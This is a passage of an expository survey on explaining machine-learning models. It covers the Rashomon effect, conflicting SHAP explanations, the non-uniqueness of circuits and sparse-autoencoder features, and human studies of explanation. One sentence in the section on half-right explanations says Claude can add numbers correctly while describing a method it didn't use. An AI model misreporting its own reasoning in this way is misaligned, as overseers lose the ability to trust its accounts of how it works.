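The pupils' data supported two very different sets of patterns about equally well, and this is common. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) explains that the name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* and refers to equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favour one of them. Breiman saw the effect as a problem for statisticians who fit a model to find out how the world works, since two models could fit the same data equally well and lead to different conclusions. He suggested combining many good models into one. But *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that there may also be many good combinations.

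Rudin regards the effect as good news. A wiggly curve usually has smoother curves close to it. If every function close to a good model is also good, then the simpler functions nearby are good too, so a dataset with many good models probably has a readable one. A small change in the data can also produce a completely different decision tree. Rudin counts this instability, which critics complain about, as an advantage because experts can then choose the tree they find easiest to read without losing accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she co-wrote, points out that good models may also differ in fairness and in their predictions for individuals, so experts can choose on those grounds too.

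McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted the good decision trees for several datasets. They scored each tree by its error plus 0.01 for every leaf, allowed at most three questions in a row, and kept every tree scoring within 0.02 of the best. For COMPAS data they found 12,785 trees on average. Many were the same model drawn differently, but 2,135 differed in their decisions.

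Even an exact explanation can mislead, because differently structured decision trees can make identical decisions. Suppose a bank refuses applicants only if they have more than two late payments and debts above half their income, and that each condition independently holds for half of all applicants. A decision tree can test either condition first without changing any decision. But Gini importance, a common measure of how well each input separates refusals from approvals, is twice as high for whichever input the tree tests second.

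McTavish and colleagues avoid this by rewriting each tree as the shortest equivalent logical formula, here "many late payments and high debts", which doesn't depend on the order of the questions. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that a computer can also efficiently decide whether two trees always make the same predictions, so trees that differ only in how they are drawn don't have to be treated as disagreeing.

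### The same decision explained by different models

The 2,135 remaining trees are a harder problem because they really are different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much explanations differ between models that reach the same decision. It applied one attribution method, SHAP, to several models, whereas Krishna and colleagues had applied several methods to one model.

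The study used 24 datasets on subjects ranging from credit to heart disease. On each, Thackshanaramana trained four models that combine many decision trees, along with logistic regression, a linear model. Their average accuracies ranged from 79 to 83 per cent. The study compared explanations only for test cases on which all five models gave the same answer, an average of 68 per cent of cases. This produced 93,510 pairs of explanations.

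In 35 per cent of the pairs, the two rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In a separate comparison, Thackshanaramana added neural networks and a second linear model:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
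| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the main cause is the hypothesis class, the family of functions a model belongs to, and proposes that the families differ in how they handle interactions. In a linear model, an input's SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, regardless of the other inputs. A tree can represent interactions, so one input's score can depend on the value of another. The study includes a theorem that the gap between trees and linear models persists with any amount of data if the true relationship contains an interaction.

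Two models can give the same output for different reasons. At (x₁, x₂) = (2, 1), the product model x₁x₂ and the linear model x₁ both output 2. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are (1, 1) for the product and (2, 0) for the linear model. Both sets of values are correct because the models are different functions.

The models in the study had even less in common, since they only had to give the same yes-or-no answer. McTavish and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME depend only on a model's outputs. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, the same version of SHAP would give them the same scores. So the study shows that models can agree on a case and still be different functions, not that one function has several conflicting explanations.

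Its evidence about the cause is also weaker than the title suggests. Neural networks agreed with each other barely more than linear models agreed with trees, which Thackshanaramana acknowledges as a limitation. In a controlled test on 20 datasets, one tree-based program correlated perfectly with itself when rerun with a different random seed, but its correlation with logistic regression was only 0.37. Thackshanaramana treats this as the central result, but a perfect correlation every time suggests that the seed made no difference, in which case the test compared a model with a copy of itself.

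When Thackshanaramana used LIME instead of SHAP on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. This may be because the study used different SHAP software for trees and for logistic regression, and the two programs can treat removed inputs differently.

### What this means for the person refused

The differences often involved the inputs people care about most. In explanations for 200 people in the Adult census data, the main inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation for the tree-based model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor who saw only the tree-based model's explanations would have less reason to suspect that sex mattered.

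A person who wants a different decision might change jobs after reading one explanation and go back to college after reading the other. Whether either change would work depends only on the model the institution uses. In the earlier example, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 doubles the product model's output but leaves the linear model's output unchanged. Thackshanaramana didn't test whether following the explanations would reverse any decisions. Rerunning the bank's own model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, would show whether the decision would change for a particular applicant, but the result may no longer hold if the bank switches to another equally accurate model.

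Thackshanaramana suggests checking how well the explanations from several good models agree, and not treating any single explanation as definitive if their average correlation is below 0.5. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to learn from a model which facts predict loan default, but less sense for an applicant asking why the bank refused her, because the bank used only one model.

Defenders of readable models can answer the problem of multiplicity in the same way. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and she promises only the first. If the bank uses the scorecard that gave our applicant nine points against a limit of seven, those nine points are the reason for the refusal, even if a thousand other scorecards would have been equally accurate. The bank can't switch to a more convenient explanation afterwards without changing the model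 it uses to decide.

This reply successfully defends faithfulness, but the choice of model can matter more to the applicant than the choice of explanation. In the 2026 study, the five models disagreed on about 32 per cent of the test cases, so for those people the decision depended on which model was used. The applicant can check every point on her scorecard and still not learn whether an equally accurate model would have approved her. To find out, she would need to know which other models the bank considered and why it rejected them.

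## Explanations of a network's internal workings

If no readable model is good enough to replace the bank's network, the bank could try to find out how the network works inside, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites the researcher Chris Olah, who compared this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A claim about how a program works is either right or wrong. If the same is true of networks, tracing the computation should lead everyone to one true explanation, whatever baseline or neighbourhood they would have chosen.

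Researchers rarely state this assumption, but their wording often implies it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from well-known papers that set out to "discover the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. The comparison with programs already gives some reason to doubt this, because different source programs can compile to identical machine code. The paper then tests the assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

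### Two ways to search

A circuit consists of some of a network's units and connections, which together carry out a particular behaviour. To test one, a researcher removes everything else and compares the outputs:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network agree)

If 40 of the 200 units in the bank's network produce the same decision as the full network for 970 of 1,000 applicants, their circuit error is 0.03. After finding this circuit, the researcher has to work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues call this order "where-then-what".

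The opposite order, "what-then-where", is to guess the algorithm first and then look for a place in the network where it might run. For example, exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This is the earlier product of +1s and −1s in another notation. One algorithm for it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

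Suppose a researcher thinks a certain unit stores the value of "both". She runs the network on (1, 1) and records the unit's value. She then runs it on (1, 0), replacing the unit's value with the recorded one. In the algorithm, the same swap makes "both" true and changes the answer from 1 to 0, so the network's answer should also change to 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With four possible inputs, there are 16 pairs to try for each stored value. This test is more demanding than circuit error because it checks the algorithm's intermediate steps as well as its output.

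### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output to compute exclusive-or. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with the unit's values on all inputs. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

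Searching in the other order didn't produce a unique answer either. Two algorithms for exclusive-or both fitted the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and together they had 159 perfect minimal mappings. A mapping specifies which units store each intermediate value and which activations count as true, and it is minimal if no broader mapping contains it. So the standard tests could not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

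The researchers repeated the experiment with many networks, widening the layers from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in searches that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in searches that began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping. The counts from searches that began with circuits are underestimates, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network.

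Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. The number fell as the researchers increased the gates from one to four, then showed no clear change. They had expected the decrease because a network with more to do should use its units more efficiently. Large networks learn many tasks, which might reduce the ambiguity, but they are also much wider, which increases it.

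### Why there are so many interpretations

One circuit in another exclusive-or network, from the appendix of the same study, has 24 interpretations. Two units in the circuit's first layer each have three levels of activation, depending on whether neither input is 1, one is, or both are. Reading a unit as a logic gate requires reducing these three levels to two, and the cut-off can go in either gap. With one cut-off the unit means "neither input is 1", and with the other it means "the inputs are not both 1". Half of the 24 interpretations give one unit the meaning "neither" and the other "not both", while the other half do the reverse, and both versions give the right output.

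These interpretations conflict about what each unit stores only because the researchers required every stored value to be either true or false. Saying that each unit roughly records how many inputs are 1 would fit both units and remove the conflict. Other interpretations differ even less. Four of the 24 agree about every unit except the output, and they disagree there only about combinations of values that the preceding units never produce. A researcher could tell these four apart by forcing the preceding units into those combinations and checking the output. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from tests that are too easy to pass.

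Better tests would not remove all of the subjectivity. In the same network, the algorithm "at least one but not both" fits perfectly with either of two first-layer units storing "at least one". Both units may well store it, in which case it would be false to claim that one of them is *the* location. Choosing the smallest circuit won't resolve this ambiguity either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different candidate for having one more unit.

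Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, so a false explanation has fewer chances to fail than it would on a task with more inputs. The researchers therefore trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last part, which had three inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier part has any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because each circuit in the last part can be combined with it. The researchers accept that language models are very different from their toy networks, but say anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

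### Circuits in language models

Language models are too large for anyone to enumerate their circuits, but a researcher can test every subset of a small group of units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 units from a language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Simba was the riddle's intermediate step, so the model had apparently stopped halfway.

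Yavuz tested how many units must be replaced to change a language model's preferred answer to a question that involves an intermediate step. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units in a small model and replaced their values with the values they had when the model processed a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Across three models, replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random units never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight units. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer.

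Separate subsets like these existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had low confidence in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had high confidence. Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. Where two separate subsets exist, "replacing these four units is enough" can be true of both, but it would be wrong to call either subset the one responsible.

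Another experiment by Yavuz shows that conclusions about a network can depend on the kind of intervention used. Setting 12 selected units to zero lowered a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed the units for the task, but there was no evidence that they stored anything about a particular city. A researcher who had only set the units to zero could easily have concluded that they stored such information.

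*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can have several faithful circuits that perform the same task but overlap little. The proof relies on the fact that many components add their contributions to the output, and different subsets of them can have nearly the same sum. For example, suppose six components contribute 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the model outputs "yes" if the total is above 6.5. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 each add up to 7, so any one pair is enough to produce a "yes". The number of possible subsets grows so quickly with the size of the model that such coincidences become unavoidable.

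However, different circuits may implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia language models. A model that has seen the sequence A B C D and then sees A B C again should continue with D. The researchers kept the task fixed, varied how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits using a program that removes connections with little effect on the output.

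The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but the models seemed to handle both kinds of words similarly. Connections that the program had selected for only one kind also helped with the other. A core shared by most of the word groups gave at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Values that a model computed from words of one frequency could also replace those computed from words of another. Even repeated runs on equally common words produced different circuits, probably because the network has several routes for the same computation and tiny differences determine which of them the program keeps.

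The tests might have been too weak to detect a difference, so the researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules. In these networks, the same tests detected differences in both the circuits' connections and what the circuits did. The copying tests could still have missed accuracy advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and they didn't examine individual features inside a component. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

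They also found that the common way of testing circuits can hide the problem. It keeps all the outgoing connections of every selected component, even those the program had removed. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices that a careful analyst could defend and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Two researchers with different circuits therefore can't assume that they have found the same mechanism, but they can check by running each circuit on the other's inputs.

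### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A researcher who starts with an algorithm has to decide how a network might store the algorithm's values. The network could store each value in its own units or spread it across a whole layer. To allow for values that are spread out, researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and then convert the list back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activations, but the definition of interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't require the map to be linear.

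Without that restriction, the test becomes empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, there is a map that aligns them perfectly. The proof makes a few further assumptions, which the researchers think are reasonable for real networks:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
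- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- Some set of activations in each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

A complicated enough map can, in effect, run the algorithm itself. Because each input produces different activations in the layer, the map can identify the input, look up the value that the algorithm would have stored, and return whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer.

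The researchers then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and Kristi then gives something away. The model has to predict that Juana receives it. The proposed algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complicated map, this algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

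This result is weaker than it looks because the map had partly memorised the names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with names it had not seen. Linear maps also gave more sensible results. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. For an algorithm for another task, even a complicated map stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, probably because it was still too small. So the theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases.

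If a map doesn't work on new names, that is a reason other than taste to reject the explanation. However, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

There was some evidence that pretrained large language models store causal variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of one storing them non-linearly, although researchers had found cases in smaller networks. But linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could even appear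 to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The same paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, because a network may store a real variable in a complicated way.

Researchers can also make the test stricter without settling how complicated a map may be. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires each stored value to have its own separate group of parts, penalises explanations that ignore causal influences, and tests changes to several values at once as well as to one at a time. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers should have to show that any component they leave out of an explanation makes no causal difference. These requirements exclude many contrived explanations, but the 2026 paper acknowledges that a complicated enough map could still pass.

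*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm respond identically to every corresponding intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To claim a location for a variable, a researcher has to defend a particular division of the network into parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that alignments between networks and algorithms aren't unique and compares circuits through their representations instead.

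### Sparse autoencoders

To trace a computation, researchers first need to know what its parts are. Single units are often a poor choice of part because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a layer's activations into features that each have one meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It converts the list of activations x into a longer list z, in which most numbers are zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up fixed directions d, one for each number in z:

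x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + a constant

Each direction is a candidate feature, and the full set is called a dictionary. In the basic design, training minimises

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The TopK design instead keeps the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero. After training, people or language models label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

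This method assumes that the network represents features as directions, adds them together, and activates only a few at a time. The user also has to choose the size of the dictionary and how sparse z should be.

These choices affect which features appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and shape, and needs two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, and needs only a single feature. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both adds 2 to the sum that λ multiplies. A single "blue square" direction rebuilds the same activations but adds only √2, or about 1.41. If the dictionary has enough room, training will therefore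 favour the combined feature, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. When they doubled the size of the smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one, including one active on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Other features in larger dictionaries were finer versions or combinations of features from smaller ones.

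To take such combinations apart, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the decomposition was far from complete, as the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions.

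Leask and colleagues conclude that "the choice of dictionary size is subjective". They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task best, which makes the choice depend on the purpose. They admit that their methods can't determine which size that will be.

### Features that depend on a random start

Two researchers could train sparse autoencoders with the same settings and still get different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features across each pair to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its directions for reading and rebuilding the activations each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction of its match.

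In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. After nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had appeared in no other run. Bigger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and the basic design produced more consistent features across runs than TopK.

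Many of the unmatched features seemed meaningful. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the other run had no close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a full list of the features the network uses.

The features vary with the random start because they are not identifiable. This variation isn't subjective in the plain sense, since nobody has an opinion about which start is correct.

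Later work suggests that much of what changes between runs is unimportant. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The paper also finds that dictionaries can be built from features that recur across several runs without making the reconstructions worse.

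*Aligned Training* (2026) changes the training instead. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the direction that detects a feature can differ greatly from the one that rebuilds it. The new method links the two by requiring their dot product to equal 1, which made dictionaries from different random starts considerably more similar. The paper also reports that an earlier design, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, seemed very stable only because all the runs began from the same starting weights, so their agreement was not evidence about the network.

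### Plausible features in random networks

A feature can also be easy to label even if it reflects nothing the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples of when it was active. It then had to use the description to tell words correctly marked as activating the feature from words marked incorrectly.

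Descriptions of features from the largest random network scored about as well as those from its trained counterpart, though the gap was wider in smaller models. The researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that words had no consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that descriptions do not score well for every network.

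The scores apparently measure whether a description fits a feature's activity, and a fitting description is easy to find if the feature is active only on one word. Even a random network passes on information about which word it received, so a feature for the word "lion" can correctly describe what the network computes. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to stay tied to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The trained networks had therefore learned something that the scores didn't show.

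*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each data point combined about 20 of them. The autoencoders were given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language, four designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43 per cent.

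When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while another design found three of the 3,200. Both experiments had a single correct dictionary, so the designs that missed it were wrong, not just different. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK less stable than the basic design, but it did better here, which is another reason not to judge a dictionary by stability alone.

The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normally trained ones. If directions close to a random start do almost as well as fully trained ones, it is less surprising that different starts lead to different features. Good scores therefore can't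 show that an autoencoder's features are the ones the network uses.

### When one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. People can instead require only that it predict the network's behaviour or help them control it, and several explanations may do this equally well. Whether that is enough for the bank depends on what the bank wants to do.

Suppose a regulator orders the bank to stop its network from using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. An engineer finds a circuit that carries the influence of postcode and switches it off. If the network has another route for the same information, it may keep refusing applicants from some postcodes. The engineer's explanation was true, but she couldn't tell from it that she had found only one of the routes. She could check the repair by rerunning the network with different postcodes.

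## What people understand from different explanations

The engineer can check her repair by rerunning the network, but finding out whether an applicant understands the bank's refusal takes experiments on people. These experiments measure four different things. Suppose the bank gives the applicant her attribution scores for late payments, debts and income. She might prefer this explanation to another. She might feel that she understands the decision. She might be able to predict what the network would do with a different application, which is what experimenters mean by simulatability. Or she might make a better decision, for example by spotting a mistake the network has made.

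Researchers can measure whether people like an explanation, or feel that they understand, just by asking them. But the answers mostly don't correlate with people's ability to predict and decide, so a questionnaire isn't enough to compare explanations.

### Which explanations people like

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed people an input, a network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 choices from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The explanations came from six methods: LIME, SHAP, anchors, two kinds of heatmap, and explanation by example, which shows the training examples that the network processes most like the new input.

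When a comparison included the examples, people chose them 90 per cent of the time for photographs, 85 per cent for heartbeat recordings and 71 per cent for spoken words, but only 44 per cent for short messages. For short messages, people preferred LIME, which marks the positive and negative words, and chose it 70 per cent of the time.

These preferences can reward the wrong thing. If a network recognises an aeroplane partly by the sky behind it, a faithful heatmap highlights the sky, but people may prefer one that highlights the aeroplane. Jeyakumar and colleagues think this helps to explain why heatmaps did badly. An engineer looking for flaws in the network needs to see the sky, and she would learn less from a photograph of a similar aeroplane, which shows that the network treats the two alike but not why. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could predict the networks better, and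 they warn against concluding that the favourites are superior. (The proposed limit of 32 concepts per explanation also rests mostly on preferences.)

People responded poorly to counterfactuals in two studies. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three styles of explanation for forecasts about business processes, and counterfactuals got the lowest satisfaction ratings. None of the styles significantly changed how confident people were in their decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with an AI's help, and those who got counterfactuals generally reported understanding less. Counterfactuals could still suit the refused applicant, because she wants to know what would have changed a decision that was already made, while the participants in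 these studies were making decisions themselves.

### Feeling that one understands

It is easy to make people feel that they understand more. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained a model's behaviour, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 and perceived trust by an estimated 0.26, both clearly above zero. These measures can't show whether the text taught people something or only reassured them.

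People can feel they understand a system less well after being tested on it. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people rated their understanding of a program that recommends restaurants to groups, then rated it lower after completing six tasks that tested that understanding. The explanations made no clear difference to the test results, which were fairly good even for people who got no explanation.

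People also judge an explanation differently once they know what it leaves out. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compared two assistants. One only told people which questions an explanation couldn't answer, while the other also directed them to information that could. With local feature scores, people who got only the warning were less satisfied with the amount of detail, but they did not find the explanation significantly harder to understand. The researchers suspect that the warning made the gaps more noticeable. If so, some people judge an explanation sufficient because they haven't noticed what is missing. Our applicant might accept her three scores until somebody points out that they don't show whether paying off her debts would help.

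Experts can be overconfident too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted people's incomes. The researchers had planted problems in the data and the questions. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which created a spike in the chart of age against income. Only four of the 11 showed any suspicion about it. One participant said that 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence and wasn't sure why, but concluded that it "makes sense". On average the participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

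The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts of an additive model, which has one curve per input, and others saw SHAP charts of a model built from many decision trees. In this comparison, those with the additive model both read their charts more accurately and felt more confident, and they found the work less demanding. But the two groups saw different models and used different software, so the design of the charts may partly explain the result.

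For about half of the participants, the researchers had also rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared at the top. These participants were less confident in the model but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they were just as willing to put the model into use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not.

### Predicting what a model will do

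To measure whether people can predict a model, researchers have to make sure participants don't succeed just by knowing the right answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a network that identifies birds, therefore counted a response as successful if it matched the network's answer, even when the network was wrong. For example, if the network mistook a sparrow for a finch, a participant who answered "sparrow" would not be counted as successful.

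Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments to isolate how explanations affect people's predictions of a network's output. Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In one test, the students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then repeated the process with explanations added to the same 16 examples, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the other test, the students predicted how the network would respond to an altered version of a case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The network was wrong in half of the cases, so knowing the correct answer didn't help students predict its output.

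The researchers tested five methods on film reviews and census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 20 points. On the reviews it added only one point. The prototype method, which compares each case with a typical one, added 10 points in the tests with altered cases. No other result was statistically significant. About one in 20 comparisons would be significant by chance, and the researchers made 20, so even these two results are uncertain. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the other methods may have helped.

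The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its answer. For the census records, an explanation that combined several methods scored 5.1, second only to LIME at 5.4, but it improved predictions by only 0.3 points. For individual answers on those records, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Ratings may be weakly linked to success, but researchers couldn't rely on them to choose a method.

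### Half-right explanations

Faithfulness scores may be a safer guide than ratings if explanations that match the model help people predict it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether they do with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A curve belonged to A if it contained an added peak and to B if it contained an added dip. The peak or dip took up 15 per cent of the curve, at a random place, and was hard to tell from the other ups and downs.

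A heatmap on each curve showed which part the AI supposedly used. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew the correct explanation and could make the heatmap wrong by an exact amount. One group saw a highlighted region that covered the peak or dip completely, while the other groups saw it shifted sideways until the overlap was 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

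| Overlap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

At 70 per cent overlap people did little better than guessing, and a further drop to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference. The experiment couldn't determine whether 85 per cent is worse than 100. So an improvement in a faithfulness score may help people a lot or not at all, depending on where it falls on the scale. Every group saw a heatmap, so the results don't show whether the shifted ones misled people or just didn't help them.

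Even the fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two said they saw no pattern. These 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, or they may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the AI was doing. Claude can similarly add numbers correctly but describe a method it didn't use.

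Many people felt that they understood the AI even when they couldn't predict what it would do. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although hardly anyone in them could predict it. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly hardly at all otherwise. The ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were wrong, which is when a warning would be most useful.

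### Readable models and missed mistakes

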